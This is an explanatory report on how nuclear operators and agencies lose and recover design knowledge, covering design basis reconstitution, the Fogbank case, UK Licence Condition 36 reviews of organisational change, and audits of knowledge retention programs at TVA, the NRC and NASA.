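Most of the six utilities had a system for tracking commitments, but Imbro found that these systems sometimes omitted technical commitments, such as promises to change the plant or its procedures in response to NRC bulletins or incident reports. Some systems instead recorded administrative details, such as which letter answered which request. Those details help a licensing department show that it has replied, but they are little help to an engineer who needs to know whether a commitment applies to a particular valve. At one utility, finding a design commitment depended on knowledgeable people searching other databases, so this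 would become harder as those people left.

Another utility kept one database of commitments that still applied and another of historical ones. Its design engineers used the first to find out what they still had to do and the second to understand features whose original commitments had lapsed.

Operators may change their commitments, and in 1999 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, published NEI 99-04, a guideline on how to do so. It distinguishes commitments from legal obligations, such as regulations and licence conditions, which have their own procedures for changes. For an ordinary commitment, staff consider whether the change could impair a safety function. They also consider why the operator made the commitment: whether it was necessary to comply with a legal obligation, whether the NRC relied on it in a safety decision, and whether it was meant to keep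 a problem from recurring. The answers determine whether the operator can make the change alone, must inform the NRC or must seek its agreement.

Suppose the plant promised monthly inspections because one type of valve tended to corrode, and it has since replaced all these valves with a type that doesn't. If the file records that corrosion was the reason, the engineers can show that the inspections no longer serve their purpose and may drop them. If it records only the promise, they must either continue inspections that may be pointless or guess why their predecessors agreed to them.

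## What happens when the reasons are lost and must be recovered?

In late 1985, NRC inspectors examined safety systems at several US plants and found operators relying on design assumptions that nobody could support. Imbro describes three of these inspections.

At Turkey Point in Florida, the trouble was in the auxiliary feedwater system. Compressed air works the valves that control the flow of water to the steam generators, and nitrogen takes over if the air fails. The plant based its operating procedures and training on an untested assumption that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes. Tests after the inspection showed that it would last only 6 to 7 minutes, so operators had a third to a half as long as they thought to bring in more.

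The plant had also lowered the low-nitrogen alarm setting from 1,000 to 500 pounds per square inch without an adequate safety evaluation. Less gas would remain when the alarm sounded, so operators would have had even less time to respond. The design required enough water for every steam generator in an emergency where both of the plant's reactors shut down at once, but the emergency procedures did not include this requirement.

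At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, staff had disconnected 2 of the 60 cells in a safety battery to keep the voltage down during charging. But a battery with fewer cells reaches its lowest usable voltage sooner when running equipment, so the utility needed to know that 58 cells were enough. Its check relied on a 1979 profile of electrical loads that left out equipment connected since then. The profile was also built from general loads and gave no references for its detailed figures. The inspectors concluded only that the check could not show that the battery was big enough, not that the battery was too small.

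At the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, design criteria for a system that injects water into the reactor at high pressure were scattered across documents, some of them outside the plant's document control. As a result, the operators' training materials contained many errors, and engineers had trouble establishing some instrument settings.

A good handover might have helped at Pilgrim, where an experienced engineer could have told a successor which documents to trust. At Turkey Point it could have done harm, because a mentor would have passed on the mistaken figure of 15 to 20 minutes in good faith, and a written record would have made it look more reliable. Only a test could correct it. At Fort Calhoun, someone needed to update an old calculation each time the plant connected new equipment.

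The inspectors concentrated on systems that plants had modified, so their findings don't show how common such gaps were elsewhere. But the findings did prompt utilities to act. When Imbro's team visited six utilities in 1989, including the owners of Turkey Point and Fort Calhoun, all six had some kind of program to rebuild their design records.

### When a plant notices the gap

Reconstitution means rebuilding a lost or incomplete design basis from surviving documents, new analysis and people's memory. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) says the usual cause of the loss is poor configuration control, meaning that the plant changed and its records did not keep up. The operator can control some causes, such as weak procedures and a lack of staff, but not others, such as the end of a relationship with a supplier. One utility in Imbro's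 survey had trouble collecting its records because the plant's designer had closed its local office and later been absorbed by another company.

Operators rarely notice during daily operation that information is missing. According to the IAEA, they tend to discover it when they plan a large change, such as raising a reactor's power, replacing major equipment or extending the plant's life. Finding out then is expensive, because the project can't go ahead safely until someone has supplied the information.

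One utility in the survey, which ran a recently built plant, considered its computerized records complete enough and saw no need to write a design-bases document for each system. Imbro was less confident, because reactor vendors had often extended earlier designs and might not have told the utility why, and the people who knew the reasons would eventually leave. Reconstitution becomes harder the longer a plant waits, because it relies partly on the memory of the engineers whose departure makes it necessary.

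### Choosing what to rebuild

An operator first decides which systems to include. The IAEA warns that any attempt at a "complete" reconstitution will probably fail. Operators have abandoned projects, drastically reduced their scope or relaxed their requirements because they had been too ambitious or had underestimated the staff time and money needed.

The older plants in Imbro's survey limited themselves to between 18 and 37 systems, mostly those needed to shut the reactor down safely and deal with accidents. One utility also considered how often it modified a system, how complex the system was and how much the plant depended on it to keep running. Frequent modification is a good reason to give a system priority, because engineers will soon need its design basis again.

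All but one of the utilities started with a pilot covering two or three systems, which can show where the gaps are likely to be. One utility found only minor discrepancies in the systems the reactor vendor had designed, but expected many more in those designed by other firms, where record keeping had been looser and more equipment had to work with other companies' equipment.

Before searching the archives, the team should write down what it expects to find. Imbro recommends a template that lists the functions a system must perform, the values it must achieve and the documents that ought to support each one. For the nitrogen supply at Turkey Point, the template would include how long the gas must last, a calculation of the amount needed and a test result. A blank entry for the test result would have revealed the problem. Without a template, a team can collect thousands of documents and not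 notice that one is missing. Only one of the surveyed utilities had used a template systematically.

### Freezing and searching the records

A running plant keeps changing during a project that lasts for years, so the team sets a freeze point, a date after which it adds no new changes to the documents under review. Otherwise it would be checking drawings that other engineers were still revising. The team lists later changes and deals with them separately. The IAEA treats the freeze point as part of controlling the project's scope.

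A team searching for lost reasons may have to screen more than a million documents for one plant, although far fewer contain useful information. Imbro found that the records were in the files of vendors and design firms, in local warehouses and among engineers' personal papers. One utility recovered part of its design basis from notes of telephone conferences, letters and minutes of meetings. It found a lot of detail this way, but often could not trace the reason for a value or work out how much margin the designers had intended.

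Where a vendor keeps its methods to itself, the utility can at least record what information exists and who holds it.

### Following one system from top to bottom

A vertical slice is a check that follows a single system from its safety requirement down to the installed equipment. At Turkey Point, such a check would run roughly as follows:

1. The requirement is that water must keep flowing to the steam generators even if the air supply to the valves fails.
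2. The reviewers look for the calculation that says how much nitrogen this takes and for how long.
3. They compare the calculation with the drawings, and the drawings with the equipment in the plant.
4. They look for a test that shows how long the nitrogen really lasts.
5. They read the procedures and training materials to see how much time operators believe they have.

A review that takes one kind of document at a time could miss the error, because the procedures and the design assumption agreed with each other but not with the equipment. The NRC's inspectors found the error by examining how a whole system functioned, and one utility planned an equivalent inspection of every system in its program.

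Imbro saw two main weaknesses in the utilities' programs. One was a lack of emphasis on checking, both that the documents, the drawings and the plant agree (which Imbro calls "validation") and that staff have copied their sources correctly ("verification"). The other was that most programs had no method for deciding which missing documents to replace and how soon.

One utility's reactor vendor wrote 18 documents covering every accident in the plant's safety analysis report, including the analysts' assumptions and the rough effect of changing each value. The utility then checked the assumptions against the plant itself, test results and emergency procedures. This approach is especially useful for know-why because an engineer can see which accident a value protects against and how sensitive the result is to it.

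### Ranking the gaps

Reconstitution raises safety questions faster than engineers can answer them. At first, the utilities treated each question as urgent, and on several occasions they either shut a plant down while they resolved one or worked extensively to show that the plant was still operating within its design basis. They soon had too many questions to handle this way, so several utilities began to rank them by risk.

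One utility estimated how likely each gap was to lead to serious damage. Its engineers identified the failure that might result and the events that would have to follow, then estimated the probability of the whole sequence. They compared that probability with reference values of 1 in 10,000 for a melted core and 1 in a million for a severe release of radioactive material. They also added up the risks from all the gaps, since many small risks can amount to a large one.

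If a gap meant that the plant was violating an NRC requirement, the utility might have to shut it down even when the estimate was low. The ranking also depends on knowing what a system is for, and that knowledge may be missing. An engineer who doesn't know that a valve prevents a certain accident will leave that accident out of the estimate.

### Replacing only the essential documents

The team can then decide what to regenerate, which means redoing a missing calculation or recreating a lost list or drawing. Imbro recommends prioritizing what the survey team called essential design documents. These support the limits in the technical specifications, or contain information that engineers and operators need to respond quickly when something goes wrong. They include lists of instrument settings, valves and fuses, and an accurate list of electrical loads, which Fort Calhoun lacked.

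For other documents, indirect evidence may be enough. For example, if the calculations for hundreds of pipe supports are missing, engineers may not need to redo them all if they reanalyse a sufficient sample and find ample margin. But if someone later proposes to modify a pipe, its supports need a fresh analysis, because there is no original to compare the change against. Test data can also justify postponing the reconstruction of an essential document if they show that the system works.

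The utility that ranked its gaps by probability built computer models of entire fluid systems instead of redoing missing calculations one by one. The models were meant to show whether the systems could still perform their functions. While building them, the engineers found several design problems that they classed as potentially high-risk, which a search for lost paperwork would probably have missed.

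Summarizing a plant's design bases is easier than filling the gaps in them. One utility had finished its design-bases document for the electrical distribution system but still lacked complete calculations of how a short circuit would affect the emergency power system. Readers of the document could easily have assumed that such a basic analysis existed.

Even a successful project may not recover the original reason. A new calculation can show that a pump delivers enough water, but not whether the designers chose that pump for safety, for its price or because they had used it at an earlier plant. Plant staff should therefore label the result as a new justification. A new justification is usually enough for running the plant, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use up the pump's spare capacity and needs to know whether the designers had a purpose for it. The same limit would apply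 to anyone reconstructing the case for a provision in an AI developer's safety framework.

### What reconstitution costs

One utility estimated that each document would take 1,500 staff hours. At that rate, a program of 18 to 84 documents would take 27,000 to 126,000 hours, or about 14 to 63 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Imbro expected a well-managed program to last three to four years, so the largest would need at least 16 people working full time.

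The estimate is one company's forecast, made while its program was under way. The IAEA later described projects that were abandoned or scaled back, which suggests that such forecasts tend to be too low. A shutdown to resolve a safety question would add the cost of lost electricity.

Operators also have to fix whatever caused the loss. The IAEA reports that they have usually investigated the causes alongside the reconstitution and improved how they control designs and records. Without such improvements, the new documents would go out of date as the old ones did, and the operator might eventually have to repeat the work.

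### Fogbank

The United States had to recover lost knowledge of another kind when it refurbished the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, needed more Fogbank, a classified material used in the warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains why making more was difficult. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and workers had dismantled all the production facilities except a small pilot plant.

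The NNSA recognized the danger early and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, it would experiment in the pilot plant. It would also consider developing a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make.

None of the precautions went as planned. The factory opened about a year late, because the schedule was unrealistic and the NNSA disagreed with its contractor over safety rules. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then lost its funding to other weapons programs. Funding resumed in 2004, and the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less work than the NNSA had intended. The NNSA had dropped the substitute at the start because the Navy preferred a material proven in nuclear tests, computer models could not yet show that a replacement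 would behave the same way, and the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its own review of an earlier warhead program, the NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007, the NNSA found problems with the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late. The GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million went on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

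The cause was a missing impurity, according to a 2009 account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, summarized in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new factory produced a purer material than the original, and the warhead design depended on the impurity. The old process had left the right amount behind without anyone controlling it, and the NNSA had to revise the new process to restore it.

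When the engineers removed more of the impurity, the change looked like an improvement. They did not know what the impurity did, so they had no reason to expect trouble.

### Did the agency forget the recipe?

The NNSA rejected the auditors' description. In an August 2009 FAQ, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprints in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line from nothing. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

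The two accounts are partly about different things. The NNSA may well have had a recipe, since its staff reconstructed the process from records. But following the recipe in a new factory did not at first produce usable material, so the recipe left out something important. The auditors' version fits the failed batches of 2007 better, and the NNSA was defending its reputation.

The auditors put much of the blame on management. They point out that the factory's late opening matches the warhead's delay almost exactly. If the factory had opened earlier, the engineers still would not have known about the impurity, but they would have had the full two years to find it. The whole $69 million should therefore not be counted as the cost of lost knowledge. The spending on the assembly plant, for example, resulted from a missed deadline that better planning might have avoided.

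### Knowledge that nobody had

The original makers of Fogbank did not know that the impurity mattered, though the case is often used to show what happens when experts retire without passing on what they know. An interviewer could have questioned the makers for weeks in 1989 without hearing about the impurity. They might have remembered which batches failed, which would have given their successors somewhere to start, but they could not have explained why the good batches worked.

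The sociologist Collins (2001) calls this kind of tacit knowledge "unrecognized knowledge", because people don't know they have it. People can pass on other kinds by working together. A colleague may reveal something he had kept to himself, mention a detail that had seemed too obvious to state, or demonstrate something he can't describe. Recovering unrecognized knowledge usually requires better science. For Fogbank, that meant investigating the failed material until someone understood what the impurity did.

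Shadowing might have preserved the process even if no one understood it. An apprentice who copied every step with the same equipment and ingredients would probably have kept making good Fogbank. The knowledge was in how the plant worked as a whole, and continuous production would have preserved it. So this kind of loss is most likely after a long break, or when someone changes the equipment or tries to improve a step. An organization that can't afford to keep a full production line open could keep a pilot plant running, store samples of the finished product and the raw materials, and repeat the process every few years.

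Detailed records can also help, even if the people who write them don't know which details will matter. If the makers of Fogbank had regularly measured its impurities and kept the results, a later team could have compared the old material with the new and spotted the difference. Jason Kritter, who runs the weapons data division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes such records in the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). Workers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado built thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented every process in detail. The plant has closed, but Kritter says the laboratory still uses the plant's records to make better decisions about producing new cores. He has an interest in showing that archives are valuable and doesn't estimate the time or money saved.

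A large archive is useful only if people can search it. Los Alamos calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of its weapons documents. Its staff now use a tool called Terrier, in which language models summarize scanned documents and pick out keywords. Weapons experts can review the results. A researcher types a question and receives passages that answer it. Terrier covers more than two million documents, about twice as many as a utility might once have had to screen for a single reactor.

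Such tools could greatly reduce the work in the search stage of reconstitution, and so weaken the case for recording only what seems important at the time. Engineers would still have to test equipment and redo calculations. Terrier's earlier software also often misread old scanned pages and indexed them wrongly. Because of such errors, an engineer who searches for a limit and finds nothing may conclude that nobody wrote down the reason.

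## How do regulators control the loss of experienced staff?

A company can abolish a job without considering what it does for safety, just as engineers at Arkansas Nuclear One left out check valves without considering what the valves were meant to prevent. Some regulators therefore require operators to review a reorganization for safety before it happens, as they would a change to equipment. Managers have to establish what the person in each affected job does for safety and who will do it afterwards.

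The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide written by and for the British nuclear industry, makes the same comparison with equipment. One of its examples is Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where people died in a fire and explosion after the company moved key experts away without adequately considering the consequences.

### Licence Condition 36

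Britain made such reviews a legal duty in August 1999 by adding Condition 36 to every nuclear site licence, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The industry had been shrinking. In 1998, regulators found that reorganization had weakened Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, leaving it with more contract staff, fewer experienced workers and unclear responsibilities for safety. The operator accepted that its culture had to change, but stressed that the regulators' report had also found the site safe.

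A minister told Parliament in January 2000 that British Energy, which ran most of Britain's newer reactors, had cut just over 1,000 jobs since its privatization in 1996 (Hansard, 2000). In March 1999, inspectors from HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety, began to examine whether the company could still meet its duties with fewer people. They looked at how it retained expertise and used contractors, among other things. *The strategy of closure*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that they made 103 recommendations. They also told the company to stop further planned cuts until it had shown that the cuts would not harm safety.

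The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now enforces the condition. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors revised in April 2026, gives its full text. An operator must have enough money and people to run its site safely. It must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify such changes by their safety significance, and document why each one is safe. If ONR orders it to halt a change, it must stop and may not resume without ONR's consent.

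### The nuclear baseline

Managers can't judge whether a change removes something important without a description of what the organization requires. In Britain this is the nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, staff numbers and competences a site needs to manage nuclear safety. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes it as the safety case for people. It should cover everyone whose work could affect safety, directly or indirectly, including people who write safety cases, maintenance workers and relevant headquarters staff. It therefore contains many more posts than the minimum crew needed to keep a plant safe overnight.

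The operator compares the baseline with its current staff and explains why the numbers are sufficient. ONR doesn't accept the existing headcount as a justification in itself. The person assigned to each role must also be able to do the job properly. If someone will be away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk.

A sample table in the Safety Directors Forum's guide shows why total headcount can mislead. Its rows add up to nine people required and 12 in post (the printed totals are 14 and 15). Policy and strategy has three more people than it needs, but the only safety manager and both senior engineers are about to retire, and another engineer has no immediate successor. The company has no plan for any of these gaps.

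### Grading a change

ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) suggests four categories for grading changes. Operators may define their own categories, but they must grade each change by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, without counting planned precautions.

| Category | Possible effect on safety | Example | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on or off the site | Sale of the operating company, or large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function | The change can't go ahead without ONR's agreement |
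| 2 | Significant, across much of the site | Transfer of key safety responsibilities, or new shift patterns | The operator gives at least 20 working days' notice, and ONR may require it to wait for agreement |
| 3 | Minor, within one plant or department | Small reduction in a team | ONR can inspect the register of changes and ask to review one |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving after a project ends | As for category 3 |

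The duty to wait for ONR's agreement before making a change normally comes from the operator's own procedures and has no formal legal basis. Condition 36 gives ONR the legal power to halt a change, though ONR expects to use it rarely. ONR can also insist on approving the procedures, after which the operator can't alter them without ONR's approval.

An operator might avoid scrutiny by splitting one large change into several small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". Inspectors check the register for this. The operator should also review the combined effect of unrelated changes, since a department can lose its expertise through a series of cuts that each seemed minor.

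### Removing a safety post, step by step

ONR gives the example of an operator that downgrades its head of safety, who then no longer sits on the board or executive. The board loses a source of independent, authoritative advice. Suppose that an operator wants to go further. Its head of safety will retire in six months, and it plans to merge the post with that of the director of operations. Under the British guides, the review would go roughly like this:

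1. **Find the roles.** Managers look up the post in the baseline. They find that its holder advises the board, checks the operations department's decisions and has duties in an emergency.
2. **Check for conflicts.** ONR says that nobody should both run an activity and oversee it. The director of operations can't take over the checking, so the managers assign it to a senior safety specialist who reports to the chief executive.
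3. **Grade the change.** ONR doesn't assign its example to a category. A significant transfer of key safety responsibilities belongs in category 2, while a change in management duties with a small effect belongs in category 3. ONR expects operators to choose the higher category in borderline cases, so this is category 2. Someone independent checks the grade.
4. **Assess the risks.** The managers consider both the new arrangement and the transition to it. They consult the head of safety, who may be the only person who knows what the job demands.
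5. **Prepare.** They plan a handover, training and a period in which the specialist shadows the head of safety. They also choose warning signs to monitor, such as overtime or a growing maintenance backlog, because accident rates would reveal a problem too late.
6. **Seek approval.** The site's nuclear safety committee may give advice, and a senior manager endorses the plan. The operator then notifies ONR at least 20 working days before the change.
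7. **Make the change and review it.** The merger takes effect only after the preparations are complete. The managers later check whether it worked, update the baseline and keep the file. They may also keep the option of reversing the change for a time.

The review would stop the original plan at the second step, before anyone had to estimate a risk. It also gives the operator a reason to start the handover while the head of safety is still there. But it does less to preserve know-why. The Forum lists loss of "critical or historical knowledge" as one of many risks to consider, and none of the steps specifically requires the head of safety to explain the reasons behind existing safety rules.

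The procedure may not apply if the operator is only appointing a new head of safety. ONR normally treats a like-for-like replacement as a matter of checking the successor's qualifications, although under its 2026 guide operators should still use their change procedures to identify any wider effects on safety. A fully qualified successor may know nothing about a decision made 20 years earlier, so an operator also needs something like a critical-knowledge audit. An AI developer that copied only the review of reorganizations would have the same gap whenever a competent newcomer replaced the author of a policy provision.

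Resignations are harder to control, since an operator can't make an employee wait for a committee's approval before leaving. The Forum acknowledges that approval in advance may be impossible when someone leaves at short notice. The operator can then only limit the effects of the departure, for example by postponing work until it finds a replacement.

### What inspectors found at Sellafield

Operators can fall short, as happened at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England. ONR rates compliance by colour, and amber means that ONR will seek improvement.

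In November 2023, ONR examined a reorganization of the engineers who support the site's spent fuel plants. Managers had made changes before the approval process was complete. A meeting about the reorganization had gone ahead without a quorum, and an important stakeholder had raised significant objections. The unit was also about 42 percent short of reliability engineers, who deal with long-term ageing of the plant. ONR gave it an amber rating. The spent fuel unit had handled a separate change of its own adequately, so the site's procedure was workable, but some managers barely followed it.

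ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) describes an inspection in June 2025 at a plant for retrieving radioactive sludge. The site had not adequately addressed inspectors' earlier concerns about succession planning and a lack of qualified staff. It generally could not show that its current workers were suitably qualified and experienced. ONR sent an enforcement letter.

A month later, inspectors looked at the staff who respond to emergencies across the site. They found enough people, but no written rationale for the baseline. According to the inspection report, also titled *Sellafield* (2025), this made the baseline harder to justify and increased the risk of losing capability in a reorganization. A manager who wanted to cut an emergency post could see that it was in the baseline, but not why the site needed it.

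Reorganization can also help. ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026) covers the merger of two units that retrieve waste from old storage silos. Inspectors found that the merger had already brought benefits, but that planning for staff and skills was not mature enough to support the work. They rated organizational capability amber, and rated training, staff qualifications and operating instructions green.

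ONR did not order a halt in any of these four cases. It used ratings, formal issues for the site to resolve and, in one case, an enforcement letter. These findings come from one large, complicated site, where inspectors rated a different unit green for the same condition in October 2025. The findings show that inspectors can find weak staffing and poorly controlled changes, but not how many accidents or losses of expertise the condition has prevented.

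### Paperwork and delay

These controls could take up managers' time with forms, and the Forum's guide alone is more than 80 pages long. ONR argues that a baseline should add little work, because any organization needs to know which people and skills it depends on. It also allows simpler procedures at low-hazard sites, and the Forum recommends approving minor changes promptly and without a safety committee. These answers are reasonable in principle, but they don't include a measurement of the work involved.

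ONR's own inspectors have seen the burden become excessive. At Sellafield in July 2025, they criticized the rules for minimum staffing in an emergency, which fall under a different licence condition. The site often defined its minimum by named roles, so one absence could count as a serious gap even when other people could do the work. Some requirements were based on hazards that the site had since reduced. The inspectors thought staff had probably kept these outdated assumptions because amending a safety case took so much administrative effort. They advised the site to define its needs by function and update safety cases sooner.

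Reviews also slow reorganizations down. The notice period for a category 2 change is about four weeks, and assessment, consultation and preparation add to that. The Forum points out that managers sometimes set unrealistic deadlines and that rushed changes can be badly designed. It also warns that a slow change can create stress and lower morale, causing key staff to leave. A long review could therefore cause some of the departures it was meant to prevent. Involving the affected staff early should help, though employment procedures may limit what managers can tell them.

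### International and American rules

The IAEA's safety requirements on leadership and management (GSR Part 2) apply the same principle more generally. As quoted by ONR, they require an operator's management system to identify changes, including organizational ones, that could have significant implications for safety, and to ensure that someone analyses them properly. Under a separate IAEA requirement for power plants, the operator must do this analysis in advance. Britain's rules add the baseline, the categories and the regulator's power to halt a change.

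An association of western European regulators has set a standard that comes closer to requiring know-why. Under it, an operator must always have enough competent staff of its own to understand the plant's design and the documents on which its licence is based, so keeping those documents on file is not enough.

The United States has traditionally focused on staffing particular posts. Section 50.54(m) of its federal regulations sets the minimum crew for a shift. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators, all licensed, and a senior operator must be in the control room. This ensures that qualified people are running the reactor, but it doesn't protect expertise elsewhere in the company. A plant could have a full crew on every shift and still lose the only engineer who understood its piping analysis. The company largely decides how to retain that engineer's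 knowledge, as the TVA did when it designed its own program.

Rules for operators also don't cover the regulator, which can lose expertise too. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to reorganize and cut staff as it did so, although some functions could grow. Condition 36 would require a British operator planning cuts on that scale to show first that they were safe, and ONR could stop them. No nuclear regulator has that power over the NRC, because the NRC is not a licensee. Its Inspector General can audit how well it preserves knowledge and recommend improvements, but can't order it to suspend a reorganization.

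## What evidence is there that retention programs and written reasons work?

An operator can judge a retention program by its activity, such as how many experts it has interviewed, or by its effect, such as how well successors do the work after the experts leave. Activity is far easier to measure. The hospital trials of handovers measured effects, but they tested a few minutes of conversation about each patient, whereas a retention program at a plant may take years to make a difference.

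### Counting activity

The IAEA suggests nine indicators for tracking a program. The table groups them and lists what a good figure would leave open.

| What the plant counts | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Interviews held, and the share of at-risk experts interviewed | Whether the experts revealed anything that their colleagues didn't know |
| Experience reports, and their quality from 1 to 5 | Whether anyone uses them |
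| On-the-job training and succession plans | Whether successors can do the work alone |
| Experts, and amount of knowledge, at high risk of loss | Whether a fall comes from training, departures or new ratings |
| Items added to training materials or technical documents | Whether trainees remember and apply them |
| Visits to the knowledge portal or database | Whether visitors found what they needed |

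The IAEA suggests completing more than 80 percent of a plant's retention plans as a possible criterion for success. A plant with ten plans would meet this by completing nine, even if the tenth was for the only person who understands an old relay. Completing a plan also doesn't guarantee a competent successor. At Sequoyah, managers could have finished every action in the plan for the T-Pipe engineer without learning whether the replacement could answer an urgent question about a pipe. To find out, they would have had to ask the replacement real questions and compare the answers with the engineer's.

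The IAEA considers its audit method proven at several plants and notes that other nuclear companies have studied it. But it concedes that "implementation is often a weak point". A poor result could therefore mean either that the method doesn't work or that managers never fully applied it.

A good result can be just as hard to interpret. At Palo Verde, the number of employees rated high-risk fell after 2010, while the program was running. But 2010 had the highest count in the series, and an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a lower one even if nobody does anything. Managers also had a reason to give lower ratings, which spared them from drawing up an action plan. To show that the program caused the fall, the plant would have needed independent ratings and a comparison group, such as departments that joined the program a few years later.

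### What auditors found at the TVA

The TVA's program won a national award for human resources practice in 2003, and Fortune praised its methods in July 2006. Two months later, the TVA Office of the Inspector General reported on how well the company's divisions were carrying it out.

In April 2006, the TVA had 41 positions in the top priority band, 23 in the nuclear division and 18 in the divisions that ran fossil fuel plants, managed the river system and dealt with customers. The human resources department had no information about progress on any of the 18. Some of those divisions may have had plans that they didn't report, but nobody at headquarters could check. The nuclear division reported its progress, which varied, and the auditors found that it was behind in both drawing up and carrying out plans.

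The audit also found a problem with the attrition risk factor. Of the employees who retired in fiscal year 2005, 64 percent left before the date they had given or the TVA had assumed. An early departure can move someone across two priority bands. For example, an employee with a position factor of 4 whom the TVA expects to leave in the fourth year has a total of 12. If she leaves this year, the total should have been 20, and managers should already have been preparing a successor.

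The 2007 figures show only 12 people in the top band. If the two counts cover the same divisions, the number fell by 71 percent in about a year. Successful training is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because successors to such positions need at least two years to prepare. Retirements and revised ratings seem more likely causes.

One of the TVA's figures comes closer to measuring an effect. Its human resources department said stricter entry requirements helped shorten training programs from 4 years to 2.5. This made it easier to replace people in time. But hiring better-qualified trainees can shorten training whether or not a company's experts pass on what they know.

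A later follow-up, TVA OIG's *TVA's Succession Planning*, found that TVA had improved its predictions of when people would leave. But it still did too little to follow up on the actions managers had agreed in their reviews of staff, and it revised the process so often that managers became frustrated. The audit covered succession planning in general, so it doesn't show what happened to the 2006 retention plans. The weakness was similar, though, because managers were better at identifying what they needed to do than at doing it.

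### What auditors found at the NRC

The NRC's Technical Specifications Branch, which has the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, reviews proposed changes, called travelers, to the model specifications. The NRC had approved 340 travelers since 1992, and the branch had documents justifying its decisions. According to NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Process for Modifying and Communicating Standard Technical Specifications* (2018), nobody had told new technical reviewers about these documents.

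The auditors warned that reviewers could unknowingly ask the industry for information on matters the NRC had already settled. They did not estimate how often this happened, and they judged the process generally efficient and effective. Still, the case shows that writing down reasons isn't enough. The branch had its reasons on file, but a newcomer who doesn't know a document exists wouldn't know to look for it.

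Managers in the branch told the auditors that knowledge management had a lower priority than other essential work. A revision of the branch's main guide to reviewing travelers had taken more than two years. The project manager and the alternate, who coordinated the work with industry, might soon be eligible to retire.

The 2019 audit of reactor closures shows that written lessons can go unused. Five reactors closed in 2013 and 2014, the first closures since 1998, and NRC staff had little experience with them. A working group recorded the staff's lessons in an October 2016 report. NRC staff and plant owners praised the report, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found in August 2019 that the NRC had not added any of its recommendations to its issued guidance, which included a guide from 2002.

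The same audit suggests that an organization can lose more by keeping a cumbersome process than by forgetting how to carry it out. The auditors thought the greatest improvement would probably come from a proposed rule, not from better knowledge transfer. Under the existing regulations, owners of closed reactors had to apply for exemptions from requirements meant for operating ones. The new rule would remove about 13 such applications and other licensing actions for each reactor, and the NRC estimated that this would save about $19 million per reactor. The one failed handover the auditors described had delayed a single item by six months.

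Six years later, the NRC had trouble establishing which of its staff were qualified. For NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), auditors looked for the records of 148 people whose positions required a qualification:

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Record found in the NRC's main systems | 85 |
| Record supplied by a division director | 15 |
| Still in training | 41 |
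| No record produced | 7 |

Excluding trainees, the NRC produced qualification records for 100 of 107 people, 15 of them only after a further request. The seven without records had years of technical experience, and the auditors gave no opinion on whether they were qualified. An agency that can't easily list its qualified staff will struggle to notice when an area of expertise is running short. The NRC had also cut, in an earlier staff reduction, many of the training coordinators who tracked qualifications.

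The inspector general planned a more direct evaluation. NRC OIG's *Annual Plan Fiscal Year 2023* includes an audit of how effectively the knowledge management program helps the NRC capture and transfer knowledge, due to start between April and June 2023. The plan gives concern about staff and budget cuts as the reason. NRC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) does not list the audit among those issued from October 2023 to March 2024.

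Audits like these mainly compare what an organization does with what its rules require. In 2018, for example, the auditors looked for places where practice fell short of federal standards for succession planning and knowledge sharing. Such audits can show that a program isn't running properly, but not how much the program would achieve if it were.

### NASA's database of lessons

From 1994, NASA's main tool for sharing experience between projects was an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System. Only 23 percent of managers had ever entered a lesson, according to a GAO survey reported in Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers found the database hard to search, and some were reluctant to discuss past mistakes.

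NASA then improved the search function and accepted lessons in more formats. A decade later, NASA OIG's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 space and science projects launched between 2005 and 2011.

| Project managers who ... | Number of 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| had used the database | 16 | 57% |
| found it useful | 6 | 21% |
| had contributed a lesson | 12 | 43% |
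| knew of the policy on contributing lessons | 10 | 36% |

The other ten users said the database had not helped their projects. One found nothing useful but was "able to say that we had checked this box". That search would have counted as a success if success were measured by the number of visits.

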